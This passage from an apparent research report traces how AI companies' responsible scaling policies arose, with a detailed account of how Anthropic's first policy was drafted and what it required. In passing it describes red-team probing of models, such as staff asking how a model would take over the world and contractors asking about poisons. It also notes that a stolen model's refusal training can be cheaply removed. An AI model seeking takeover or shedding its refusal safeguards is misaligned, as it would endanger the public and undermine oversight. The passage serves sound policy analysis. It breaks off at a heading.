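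In one sentence of the filing, Anthropic wrote that people inside the company, as well as outside researchers, regulators and policymakers, had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and Lansing both quote the sentence, which gives no date for the concerns. The statement was also less against Anthropic's interest than it seems, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that shareholders cannot complain later that they weren't warned.

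Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. If so, founders have reason to stress principle when talking to safety researchers and ordinary business when talking to investors. A claim they make to both is more believable than one they make only to the audience that wants to hear it.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is most reliable on who holds power at the company now. According to its cover, a special share will give the founders 50.1 per cent of the vote on most shareholder matters, while an independent trust can choose a majority of the board. Anthropic was to issue that share just before the offering, so the arrangement cannot show who had final authority over the scaling policy in 2023.

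### The missing documents

The most useful records are ones that no company is known to have published.

- Dated drafts would show when the main ideas entered each policy. If Anthropic had a draft with a capability threshold in it before 30 November 2022, the surge could not have inspired that part. Comparing the drafts from before and after July 2023 would show what the company changed once it had made its promises at the White House.
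- Board minutes, or at Google DeepMind the equivalent record of an executive decision, would show who approved each policy and what reasons they heard. Minutes can be cautious, since their authors know that a court may read them one day, but even a bare entry would date the decision.
- Messages between the companies and ARC Evals would show who approached whom. ARC Evals may have spent months pressing a plan on reluctant executives, or a company may have asked it for one after a call from a minister. The published acknowledgements fit either story.
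- Correspondence with the British and American governments would show whether officials asked for capability thresholds or learned of them from the companies. The most important letters are those from before Donelan's request of September 2023.

Board minutes would be the most useful of these. Even if drafts and messages showed that insiders had a complete plan ready in 2022, they might not show whether leaders would have approved it without outside pressure.

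## Founders' risk beliefs and company safety commitments before 2023

Without board minutes, the best evidence of what leaders would have approved on their own is what they said and promised before ChatGPT came out. Years before the public took much interest, several founders had warned that AI could be catastrophic. They had also made safety promises, some unusual for technology companies, but none made training or releasing a model depend on a test result.

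### What the founders believed

Shane Legg, who co-founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, has the longest record of discussing AI risk. In 2011 he said that human extinction would probably happen eventually and called AI the "number 1 risk for this century", according to NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*, published the week after Google bought DeepMind in 2014. That same year, 2011, he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50 per cent. He told TIME that he had first made this forecast more than two decades before the interview, and that he used to bring up the subject and its risks to see how people reacted, since many found it "completely bonkers".

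The most useful evidence of Demis Hassabis's beliefs about AI risk is the unusual agreement he and his colleagues negotiated with Google about who would control any human-level AI they built.

In 2015, before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote two blog posts on the danger of superhuman machine intelligence. In one, which a LessWrong user copied into *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, he called it "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought such a machine could kill everyone without being hostile. It might clear people away to get the resources they use, as people wash bacteria off their hands. In June 2015 he told a conference audience that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Galef (2015) reports in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* that he also said he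 would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research if he were President Obama.

The blog posts are better evidence of Altman's beliefs than his emails to Elon Musk later that year, because when he wrote the posts he had no AI company to promote and was not asking anyone for money. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman thanked several people, especially Dario Amodei, for reading drafts. The future heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore discussing the danger eight years before either company had a scaling policy.

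It is harder to tell what Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman, believed about risk in 2018. His best-known safety work, with OpenAI's Superalignment team and then at his own company, Safe Superintelligence, began after ChatGPT's release, so it is weak evidence of his earlier beliefs.

The people who later founded Anthropic had been working on AI safety since at least 2016. Amodei writes that he joined the field in 2014 in the hope of speeding up medical research, and soon faced the "haunting question" of whether to work on AI at all. In 2016, while at Google, he and several colleagues wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of research problems such as how to stop a cleaning robot from breaking things. In a recorded conversation between the founders that Anthropic published, one of them called the paper "almost a kind of political project". Few researchers took safety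 seriously, so this founder talked to 20 colleagues at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, to build support for publishing it. The founder thought the list of problems had not held up well, but that the paper had helped persuade the field that the subject was real.

The founders were speaking years later, when the story flattered them. A more reliable source is the Future of Life Institute's interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), which Dario and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, gave nearly nine months before ChatGPT came out. Asked about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, Dario said that it was "part of the motivation for what we do". He was also rather cautious, calling the case for worry "an argument with many steps" that seemed at least potentially legitimate, and he doubted how much value there was in talking about it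 a lot at that point. The interviewer's listeners would have welcomed stronger language, and the Amodeis were using the interview to recruit staff, so his moderation suggests that he was describing his real view.

### Promises of caution and if-then commitments

A restaurant that promises to take hygiene seriously leaves the cook to decide what that requires on a busy day with a full fridge. It could instead promise that the cook will throw out the meat if the fridge is above eight degrees at the morning check. The restaurant has then made the decision in advance, and an inspector with a thermometer can tell whether it kept its promise.

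An AI company that promises to develop AI safely or to put humanity before profit is making a general promise of caution. An if-then commitment needs a trigger, a consequence, and a test that can show whether a model has reached the trigger. Without the test, nobody will know when the commitment applies.

Altman came fairly close to proposing a scaling policy in 2015. He suggested safeguards for development "beyond a certain checkpoint", such as working only on computers with no network connection, requiring a human to approve each step in a program's self-improvement, and having outsiders review parts of the code. Companies would also periodically show regulators what their systems could do. But he did not say what the checkpoint would be, and he wanted governments to impose the rules. He said that building such safeguards, "if it is possible at all", would take a huge amount of research.

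#### DeepMind's ethics board

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up a board to review the safety and ethics of DeepMind's work. According to 9to5Google's summary of a later account in the magazine *1843*, which relied on a person familiar with the deal, the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before the sale. The contract reportedly stopped Google from taking control of DeepMind's technology on its own and gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI), "whenever it may be created". AGI means AI that can do practically any mental task a human can.

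The agreement's trigger was the arrival of AGI, but the published description includes no test for it. The consequence was also quite different from the one in a scaling policy. The contract determined who would control the system, not what safeguards it would need, so a board with sole control could have released it immediately. Nothing in the description would have applied to a weaker model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

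The agreement is still good evidence that DeepMind's founders were willing to bargain over safety when they had leverage, because they could have asked for more money instead. But founders selling their company usually want to stay independent of the buyer, and an ethics board gave DeepMind's founders a respectable reason to ask for independence.

#### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of its principles, in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI feared that the late stages of AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The company would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

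OpenAI's promise to give up and help a competitor is the most striking that any of the three companies made before 2023, since companies rarely offer to do this. It specified a 50 per cent chance of the rival building AGI within two years, but that is a forecast, and no test of a model could have confirmed it. OpenAI would also have decided whether the rival shared its values and cared enough about safety.

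The clause did not restrict OpenAI's own models. If OpenAI was in the lead, it had nobody to assist and could continue developing its models. A scaling policy, by contrast, applies most strongly to the leader, whose models are likely to reach a dangerous ability first.

OpenAI continued to cite the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which listed it alongside a cap on shareholders' returns as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The principles Altman published in April 2026 omit it, though he expected that OpenAI would at times need to work with governments and rival projects to solve serious safety problems before going further.

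OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, its largest backer, also included a condition about AGI. Willison explains that for many years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end if AGI arrived. The two companies were therefore willing to make a great deal of money depend on what AI could do. As in DeepMind's contract, the condition applied only at the end point of AI development, so it did not limit any earlier model.

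#### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early relative of the models behind ChatGPT, when it announced the model in February 2019. It released a small version at first, larger versions during the year, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

OpenAI initially withheld the full GPT-2 model because it was concerned about misuse. In the founders' conversation, one of them remembered sitting in an airport in England, using GPT-2 to write fake news articles, and messaging Amodei that it might have "huge policy implications". This was a very informal dangerous-capability evaluation. OpenAI had not announced beforehand what result would make it withhold a model, or what would later allow it to release the full one, and its caution with GPT-2 did not commit it to doing the same with later models.

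Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect, but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing each generation of models so that society can adapt before the next one arrives. The main lesson OpenAI drew from its most famous act of restraint was therefore about how to release models rather than when to stop building them.

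#### Anthropic's legal form and the first Claude

Anthropic's founders set it up in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Daniela Amodei said in the 2022 interview that shareholders of an ordinary company could sue it for failing to maximise their returns, and that this form gave Anthropic more protection if it put the mission first. In her example, investors might want to sell a language model whose outputs the company thought unsafe, but Anthropic could do more research on it first.

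Her example resembles a scaling policy, but the legal form only permits the company to hold the model back, without requiring it, and the directors decide what counts as unsafe. She said that apart from this protection, the structure had little bearing on product decisions. Dario Amodei thought its more important function might be to set expectations for investors and employees. That could matter later, since an investor who has accepted the mission is less likely to object to a costly safety policy.

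The founders also described a limit on their own pace. Dario said that Anthropic should work on models reasonably close to the state of the art, but should not race ahead, build models "way bigger than other orgs are building them", or stir up excitement about giant models. Because this limit depended on what rivals built, Anthropic could build much larger models if they did and still stay within it, however dangerous the models had become.

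Anthropic applied a similar standard to its first Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and did not release to the public. In March 2023 it said that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research, and had begun to offer it more widely now that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art was smaller. ChatGPT had done much to close that gap. So Anthropic changed its decision because of what other companies had released, rather than because it had found that Claude was safe.

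Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in mid-2022 is probably the best evidence that the founders would give up a commercial advantage for caution before anyone was pressing them to. A release then would have put the company months ahead of ChatGPT. But Anthropic explained the decision after the surge had begun, when restraint had become good publicity. The company also had only about 35 employees in March 2022, so it might have struggled to run a popular product even if it had wanted one.

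| Promise or decision | Trigger | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's proposal to governments, 2015 | An unspecified "checkpoint" | Companies show regulators what their systems can do | Isolated computers, human approval, outside code review |
| DeepMind's agreement with Google | The creation of AGI | None described | An ethics board takes control |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A careful rival is close to AGI | None; OpenAI makes a forecast | OpenAI stops competing and helps |
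| Staged release of GPT-2, 2019 | None set in advance | Informal trials | OpenAI delays the full model |
| Anthropic's legal form, 2021 | None | None | Directors may put the mission before profit |
| Withheld Claude, 2022 | Claude is well ahead of public models | Comparison with rivals' models | Anthropic keeps Claude for research |

### From fear to policy

Someone who thinks that the founders' beliefs would have produced scaling policies without the surge has to defend three steps:

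1. Before the surge, the founders believed that AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. People who believe this, and who run a company that might cause the catastrophe, will act to prevent it.
3. Sooner or later, their actions would have included a published policy with capability thresholds.

The evidence for step 1 is strong for Legg, Altman and Dario Amodei, who all expressed the belief before ChatGPT, and weaker for Hassabis and Sutskever. But the step covers only founders, and DeepMind has belonged to Google since 2014. Legg's statements in 2011 don't show what Google's executives would have agreed to.

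Step 2 also has some support, because the founders did act on their fear, and some of their actions required sacrifices. But the same fear led them to do very different things. DeepMind's founders wanted a board to keep control of AGI. OpenAI's founders announced in December 2015 that they wanted the benefits of AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Galef quotes a 2015 remark in which Altman predicted both the end of the world and great companies.

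*Should AI Be Open?*, a 2015 Slate Star Codex essay, objected to OpenAI's plan to spread AI widely with a parable. Leaders worry that one country will monopolise atomic weapons, so they send every household instructions for building a cheap bomb that explodes if anyone assembles it slightly wrong. Within a week the world is in ruins. The essay agreed with OpenAI's founders that AI could be extremely dangerous, but argued that spreading it widely would increase the danger rather than reduce it. Knowing that a founder feared AI in 2015 would therefore not have been enough to predict whether that founder would favour spreading it.

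This makes step 3 the weakest in the argument. Between 2011 and 2022, founders who feared AI's risks produced a contract, a charter, a research agenda, a staged release and a new company, but no scaling policy. Defenders of the argument have to explain why these founders would have produced one next.

### Why not before 2023?

A man who has feared fire since childhood buys a smoke alarm at forty. His fear explains why he wanted one, but not why he bought it at forty rather than thirty. A neighbour who hears that there was a fire in his street the week before will think she has found the reason.

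The same objection applies to the founders' beliefs. Altman was already afraid of AI in 2015, and Amodei was working on its risks by 2016, years before the first scaling policies. Such long-held fears cannot by themselves explain why the policies began in 2023. Public and government attention rose sharply in the months before Anthropic published its policy, so it clearly explains the timing better than the founders' beliefs do.

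Anthropic's founders, at least, also gained authority. While they worked at Google and OpenAI, they could write papers and argue with executives, but they could not commit either company to anything. At the beginning of 2021, seven of them left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Dario Amodei said in 2022 that they had wanted an organisation that could make all its strategic decisions with scaling and safety in mind. Their earlier lack of authority answers the objection for the years before 2021, but not for the more than two and a half years afterwards, when they had both the fear and the power to act on it and published no scaling policy. They were busy building a small company where, by Daniela Amodei's count, about one and a half people worked on policy.

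In their recorded conversation, the founders also offer the explanation that the field punished people who took powerful AI seriously. One said that in 2014 there were "some things you couldn't say". Another remembered a kind of ban on ambition, which also made it hard to talk about safety, because people don't usually worry about the dangers of a technology they expect to fail. One founder thought the field's aversion to risky ideas had lasted until about 2022.

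This is probably stronger evidence that the surge caused the policies than that the founders did. If ridicule held the founders back, whatever ended the ridicule made the policies possible. Success at scaling up models had begun to reduce it before ChatGPT, and public alarm may have ended it. Because the two happened at about the same time, we can't tell from the founders' recollections how much each contributed.

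The objection shows only that belief did not set the date. The moderate version of the claim about insiders requires only that at least one company would have published thresholds by the end of 2024 without public alarm. Similarly, the man in the example might have bought the smoke alarm the following year even without the fire in his street, perhaps because he was about to install a wood stove. To defend the moderate version, someone has to identify what else would have led founders to turn a long-held fear into a policy.

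### The same people scaled fast

The founders also did much to build the technology they feared. Clark (2018), who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, wrote in testimony to Congress that much of OpenAI's research was "about pushing the frontiers of AI capabilities". He listed safety research as one of several contributions, alongside a system that could beat human champions at the video game Dota 2. OpenAI wrote in its Charter, published the same month, that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

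Anthropic's founders had played a central part in OpenAI's work on GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more data, computing power and parameters. Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that Dario Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay their release. For GPT-3, he proposed using all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once. Some colleagues argued for scaling up more gradually.

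A critic can reasonably ask whether people who behave like this are really afraid. The founders answer that they scaled up models for the sake of safety. One of them said in the recorded conversation that OpenAI's safety team did the scaling research because forecasting AI's progress would help people take safety seriously. Another said the team scaled up models because it wanted to use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models by having people rate their answers, and the early models "weren't smart enough" for it.

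Amodei's earlier statements support that explanation. In 2019, well before the surge, he told Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation with people about human values. In the 2022 interview he described large models as a laboratory in which researchers could study, in a mild form, the problems that more powerful systems would have. He has since conceded that the strategy has a drawback, writing in his 2026 essay that Anthropic can raise the industry's standards more effectively from the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

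So fast scaling does not show that the fear was fake. But a simple version of step 2 predicts that fear would lead directly to restraint, and it did not. These people wanted to build powerful AI and were afraid of it, and a scaling policy suits them well because it lets training continue until a test finds something dangerous. It suits a company that cares only about profit nearly as well, for the same reason, so the policies' permissive design is poor evidence of what the people who wrote them feared.

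### The missing tests

The best candidate explanation for why the founders did not write scaling policies before 2023 is that the technology was not advanced enough. On this view, they had no workable tests, and no models capable enough to be worth testing for catastrophic abilities.

In a 2022 interview, Daniela Amodei said that the field still lacked a common language for which outputs or metrics it cared about measuring. Without one, she thought, it was hard to set standards "around what safety even means". She had previously worked at the payments company Stripe, where regulation constrained the business every day, and she was surprised that AI had so little. She said that a developer who wanted to behave well had no clear guidelines, and that "every lab is kind of figuring that out on its own". Anthropic's small societal impacts team was working on AI evaluations, and the company was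 helping an American standards agency with a framework for managing AI risk.

Dario Amodei explained that testing was difficult because a language model can respond to any topic, and its developers do not know how it will respond until somebody tries. For example, hundreds of users might talk to a model for days before one asked about cricket, and only then would anyone learn whether it could answer correctly, could not answer or gave false answers. The same is true of a subject such as making poisons. To rule out a dangerous ability, testers have to think of it and then try hard enough to bring it out.

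The scaling laws describe a smooth improvement in how well a model predicts the next word, but particular skills can appear suddenly. Dario said that a model with five billion parameters always failed to add three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion got the answer right 70 or 80 per cent of the time. If a dangerous ability arrived in the same way, tests on one model would do little to predict whether the next model had it. This is a reason to fix a threshold in advance and test each new model against it, but it also helps explain why nobody in 2022 could have said with much confidence where the threshold should be.

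The interview also provides some evidence for step 3. Dario expected governments to regulate AI at some point, and thought that laws would work best if they formalised practices that companies, academics and nonprofits had already found to be good. He said that a law written before the technology exists may not even use the right categories. A founder who thinks this has a reason to develop and publish a voluntary standard, even without public alarm. He did not mention capability thresholds, so the interview shows that he had a motive to publish some standard, but not that he was already planning the 2023 policy.

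Rough tests already existed, which weakens the reply. OpenAI's staff had tested GPT-2's ability to write fake news in 2019. By March 2022 Anthropic's staff were asking their models how the models would take over the world, while contractors tried questions such as which poison would kill a neighbour's dog. The companies had no agreement on how bad an answer had to be before they acted, or on what they would do then. They could have made a crude promise and improved it later. In 2018 OpenAI promised to help a rival that was close to building AGI, without waiting for a test of how close a rival was.

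Still, crude promises about weak models would have had little effect. If a company had set a threshold for help with biological weapons in 2019, every model would have fallen so far below it that the company would not have had to act. Such a threshold became practical only when models began to approach these abilities, and the people who tested them privately in 2022 saw this before the public did.

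If technical progress set the timing of the policies, founders who feared AI's risks and had the authority to act should have started work on if-then rules once the models were capable enough, whether or not ministers were interested. Anthropic roughly fits this, since its founders date their first conversation about capping scaling to late 2022. OpenAI fits much less well, since Altman had written about checkpoints in 2015 but the company did not publish a scaling policy until sixteen months after it finished training GPT-4.

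## How Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was conceived and written

The earliest date that Anthropic's founders give for their scaling policy is late 2022, when one of them recalls first discussing the idea with Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center. This founder, almost certainly Dario Amodei, was speaking in a conversation that Anthropic published in December 2024. He also remembers writing at least one draft himself, and Amodei had said the same of himself at the British summit in November 2023. Another founder in the conversation credits the big ideas to "Dario and Paul and Sam and Jared".

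### From one cap to several thresholds

Amodei and Christiano began with a single cap, under which Anthropic would stop scaling at a particular point until researchers had solved certain safety problems. Amodei came to find it "kind of strange" to set one cap and later remove it, so the plan changed to a series of thresholds. At each threshold, the company would test whether a model had a dangerous ability, and it would add safety and security measures as the danger grew.

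A city worried about fires in tall buildings faces a similar choice. It could ban all buildings over five storeys until engineers had solved fire safety, or it could require a second staircase above five storeys and sprinklers above ten. The staged rules make more sense when nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, and builders accept them much more readily because they can keep building. An AI company that wants to train bigger models has both reasons to prefer thresholds, so we can't tell from the change of plan whether caution or commerce mattered more.

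Amodei also thought that a third party should design the policy, since other companies would be less likely to adopt a rival's. Christiano "went off and designed it" while Anthropic worked on its own version. The founders therefore hoped from the start that rivals would copy the policy, in what Anthropic later called a race to the top. Their hope does not explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind later wrote their own policies.

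### Before or after ChatGPT

"Late 2022" could mean before or after ChatGPT's release. If it means the last three months of the year, ChatGPT was out for 32 of those 92 days. Even a conversation in December could hardly have been a response to government pressure. The pause letter did not appear until March 2023, and the White House announced its commitments in July.

A December conversation could have been a response to competition. Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, told Wiblin in 2024 that before ChatGPT, AI researchers thought the technology was powerful, but "the world hadn't really caught on" and there was less commercial pressure. Founders who saw ChatGPT succeed might well have wanted a rule to restrain a race. This possibility only slightly weakens the claim that insiders caused the policies, because ChatGPT and the competition it set off would have existed even without the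 surge.

The idea also appears earlier, in *Who's hiring?* (Buonanno and Lizka, 2022), a forum thread for job advertisements that ran from May to September 2022. ARC Evals advertised there for technical staff and said it wanted to create measurements that AI companies could make commitments around. In its example, a company whose model reached a certain capability threshold would not train a larger one until it had reached a certain alignment threshold. (Alignment is how reliably a model does what its developers intend.) ARC Evals was therefore describing an if-then commitment about training before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

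The advertisement also affects who deserves the credit. Christiano's organisation was already working towards if-then commitments when, by Amodei's account, he and Christiano first talked about capping scaling. Amodei may have thought of a cap independently, but the version with tests and thresholds looks much like what ARC Evals was already trying to make possible. It is therefore fairly clear that the idea came from the evaluators, that an Anthropic founder helped to develop it, and that it did not depend on the surge.

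Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals (now METR) published the concept. Amodei mistakenly recalls that Anthropic announced its policy a month or two after Christiano announced the concept. He was probably thinking of when Christiano showed the design to companies in private. That would fit Anthropic's text, which refers to a framework still in development, and ARC Evals' statement that it had been consulting several parties.

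The mistake doesn't make Anthropic look better, since it contradicts Amodei's claim at the summit that the company was first, but it is a reason not to trust "late 2022" to the nearest month. Such mistakes are easy to make. Wiblin, who had no stake in the matter, wrongly dated Anthropic's publication to October 2023 when he interviewed Joseph only eight months after it.

### The plan of March 2023

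The first sign of a decision by Anthropic as an organisation is in its *Core views on AI safety*, a long statement of strategy dated 8 March 2023. Anthropic planned "in the near future" to make "externally legible commitments", meaning ones that outsiders could understand. It would develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards, and it would let an independent organisation evaluate its models. A copy on a discussion forum includes the sentence announcing these plans, so Anthropic probably did not add it later.

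This sentence is the strongest dated evidence that insiders caused Anthropic's policy. It already contains a capability threshold and a condition on further development. Anthropic published it six days before GPT-4 came out, two weeks before the pause letter and more than four months before the White House commitments. It is also stronger evidence than a private conversation, because the company itself made the promise, and people with the authority to do so had presumably agreed.

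However, ChatGPT had been out for 14 weeks by then, and Anthropic explained that it was publishing its views because more people had become aware of AI progress. The surge had begun to influence the company's public statements, and it could have influenced its plans too. But the promise is a single sentence at the end of a passage about the difficulty of doing safety research on powerful models, and Anthropic would probably have put it somewhere prominent if the main aim had been to impress people. The surge better explains why Anthropic published the statement than why it included that sentence.

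The evaluators also hoped to act before governments did. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, a talk from early that year, Barnes (2023) proposed writing good standards "before that much policymaker and government involvement". Some friendly companies would sign up, and governments could then make the standards mandatory.

Barnes was often asked why companies would agree. Part of her answer was that people who disagreed about AI's dangers might still make promises that applied only if a model showed abilities they did not expect, or did not expect soon. Someone who doubts that those abilities will ever appear would expect such a promise to restrict them very little, so it is easier to obtain but weaker evidence that they are worried. Anthropic, however, expected when it published its policy that the rules for its next safety level would become "difficult, binding constraints", perhaps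 within a year or two.

### Who wrote the text

Amodei told the summit that he had spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time on the policy for three months. He wrote several drafts from scratch and devised the system of safety levels. One of his co-founders spent half of their time on it for three months. Two of the company's most senior people therefore put in about two months of full-time work between them on a document that Anthropic could have left to its policy staff. Amodei was urging other companies' leaders to get involved, so he had some reason to emphasise his own part. But his account fits the founders' conversation, in which one of them guesses that the policy went through more drafts than any other document at the company.

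Outsiders shaped the technical parts of the policy. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration" and wrote that it had consulted Christiano and the team while developing its tests for self-replication. People working on a report for RAND, a research institute, advised on protecting model weights from theft.

ARC Evals probably wrote some of the policy's text. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023) discussed Anthropic's policy a month after it came out, and someone who replied, apparently a colleague of Christiano's, mentioned a testing method "that we helped draft". Under that method, a model passes a task even if it succeeds in only 10 per cent of its attempts, and testers spend about $1,000 on computing for each task. This was a substantial contribution, because such details determine how easily a model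 sets off the policy's safeguards.

Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of the ARC Evals framework "as well as emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the European Union and the United States. This is evidence that company insiders were not the only influence on the policy. Anthropic did not specify what it had taken from the proposals, but they most likely influenced the rules for its existing models, which it noted overlapped substantially with its White House commitments. ARC Evals had more influence on the stricter rules for future models.

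The origin of the phrase "responsible scaling" is less clear. When ARC Evals published its proposal, it cited earlier discussions of responsible scaling by a California state senator and by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary. The politicians may have picked up the phrase from people ARC Evals was consulting. Even if they didn't, the 2022 job advertisement makes it very unlikely that they supplied the basic idea.

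Anthropic's leaders wrote most of the policy, ARC Evals contributed to the tests, and governments influenced some of the ordinary precautions. The overall authorship is fairly clear, but outsiders can't tell who wrote particular sentences without seeing the drafts.

### What version 1.0 required

The policy covers catastrophes that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic's examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each level has one set of rules for possessing a model, because thieves might steal it, and another for using or releasing it.

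| Level | Abilities | To train or store the model | To use or release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program | No measures | No measures |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable to be of much use; Anthropic placed Claude 2 here | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Rules for users, training to refuse harmful requests, a published description of each major model |
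| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse than search engines and textbooks create, or early signs of autonomy | Security that is likely to stop criminals and terrorists, and that makes theft expensive even for a state | World-class experts try to get dangerous help from the model and fail |
| ASL-4 | Anthropic must define these before it trains an ASL-3 model | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

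A model counts as ASL-3 even if it does not yet have the dangerous ability, as long as someone could bring it out for less than 1 per cent of what the model cost to train. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the limit is $1 million. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests does not lower its level, because someone who stole the model could cheaply train the refusals away.

#### The tests

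Anthropic promised to test for the next level's abilities every three months and whenever it had increased a model's "effective compute" fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better training methods. Amodei told the summit that the computing power available for AI was growing eightfold each year. If Anthropic's effective compute grew at that rate, it would quadruple about every eight months.

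The tests are meant to give a warning before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic aimed to set each warning point so that a model would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that falls just short of the warning point at one test will have at most about four times as much effective compute by the next. This leaves the company a margin of about one and a half times in effective compute in which to finish testing. The method works only if the warning points are in the right place, and Anthropic admitted that designing such tests was still a young area of research.

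#### The duty to pause

When a model reaches a warning point, training can continue if the next level's security is ready. Otherwise Anthropic must pause and investigate. If it decides that the test was too cautious, it may write a better one and resume training. If not, it must wait until it has defined the next level and put the security in place. If the model has already reached the next level, the company must immediately lock down access to its weights, and senior staff must consider whether to delete them.

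Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. This is a more convincing sign of intent than the promise to pause, because a company that has already spent the money it would need during a pause has a strong reason to decide that its tests were too cautious.

One clause allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules substantially in an extreme emergency. Its example was an imminent global catastrophe that AI could help prevent, brought on by a rogue state scaling recklessly. Anthropic would have to consult governments first and, as far as possible, make its case in public.

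#### The board

Anthropic said when it announced the policy that its board had approved it. The board also had to approve any change, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel whose members have no financial stake in the company. Christiano was a member at the time. A Responsible Scaling Officer would report to the board and the trust every quarter and point out any failures.

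Christiano thought board approval would at least make any change to the policy deliberate, but he wanted effective independent oversight. He also called the tests "extremely rough and preliminary". He had designed the framework behind the policy and had an obvious interest in its success, so these criticisms make his general praise more believable.

### Why Anthropic's leaders approved it

At the summit, Amodei explained the policy mainly by pointing out that nobody can predict when a model will acquire a particular skill, such as the ability to help build a biological weapon. He asked his audience to imagine a car industry in which any new car might suddenly gain a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. A manufacturer would need to test every new car for powers nobody had designed, and to decide beforehand what to do if it found one.

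Amodei had described the same unpredictability in his 2022 interview, before ChatGPT, so this argument does not depend on public alarm. The unpredictability is a good reason to run regular tests and plan how to respond to them, but a company could have kept both the tests and the plan private. His separate reason for publishing them was that he hoped the policy would be a prototype for regulation, and that other companies and governments would improve on it.

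Christiano gave a similar explanation in an October 2023 interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He thought that current models posed little risk of catastrophe, so the most important thing a company could do was notice when that changed and have a reasonable plan for it. He had been pushing several companies to adopt such policies. Those most interested tended to be run by people who thought catastrophic harm was plausible within about five years, and he said there was "not that long a list of suspects". If he was right, a company's interest depended on what its leaders believed, even though every major AI company was facing the surge. That helps explain why Anthropic went first. He declined to discuss the other companies in detail, so his remark is hard to check.

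Holden Karnofsky, who then worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, helped to develop the idea with ARC Evals in 2023 and to pitch it to companies. In 2026 he described three goals:

- The policies would put pressure on companies to improve their safeguards. A company that had publicly called a safeguard necessary would be embarrassed to fall short.
- They would let companies try out practices that governments could later require.
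- They would help people to agree on which abilities were dangerous and what to do about them.

Karnofsky hoped that if governments became serious about AI risk, they would treat the companies' policies as a minimum. If governments lost interest, the policies might be the best protection available. This suggests he would have pitched the idea without the surge too, perhaps with more urgency. Christiano wrote something similar at the time. He had mostly advocated voluntary policies where the likely alternative was less action rather than more.

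Karnofsky also said that a large voluntary pause had never been a core goal. This doesn't fit well with what his colleagues wrote in 2023. Christiano listed a greater chance of a pause among the benefits of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic committed to pausing if its safeguards fell behind. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025 and was defending a looser version of the policy when he gave this account, so he had a reason to play down the original promise. He may still have been describing his own hopes accurately, since he made clear that he was speaking only for himself.

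People at Anthropic also gave practical reasons for liking the policy. Joseph told Wiblin that it put the safety teams under the same pressure as the product teams, because a model that needed new safeguards could not earn money until the safeguards were ready. He also thought sceptics would more readily support precautions that applied only if tests found a danger. One founder made a similar point about people outside the company who expected slower progress. These reasons are believable, but Joseph and the founders gave them after the policy had been in force for months, and they may have discovered some of its advantages only by using it.

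The policy also placed little burden on Anthropic when the board approved it. Anthropic assured customers that it would not change how they used Claude or make its products less available. The heavier requirements would apply to later models. A board that cared mostly about reputation could therefore have approved it too.

Anthropic's approval of the policy is easier to explain than it would be at most companies. Its chief executive, the person best placed to block the policy, helped to conceive it, promised something like it in March 2023 and wrote several of the drafts. There is no sign that ministers had to persuade him. The board's reasons are less certain without its minutes.

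### Why September 2023

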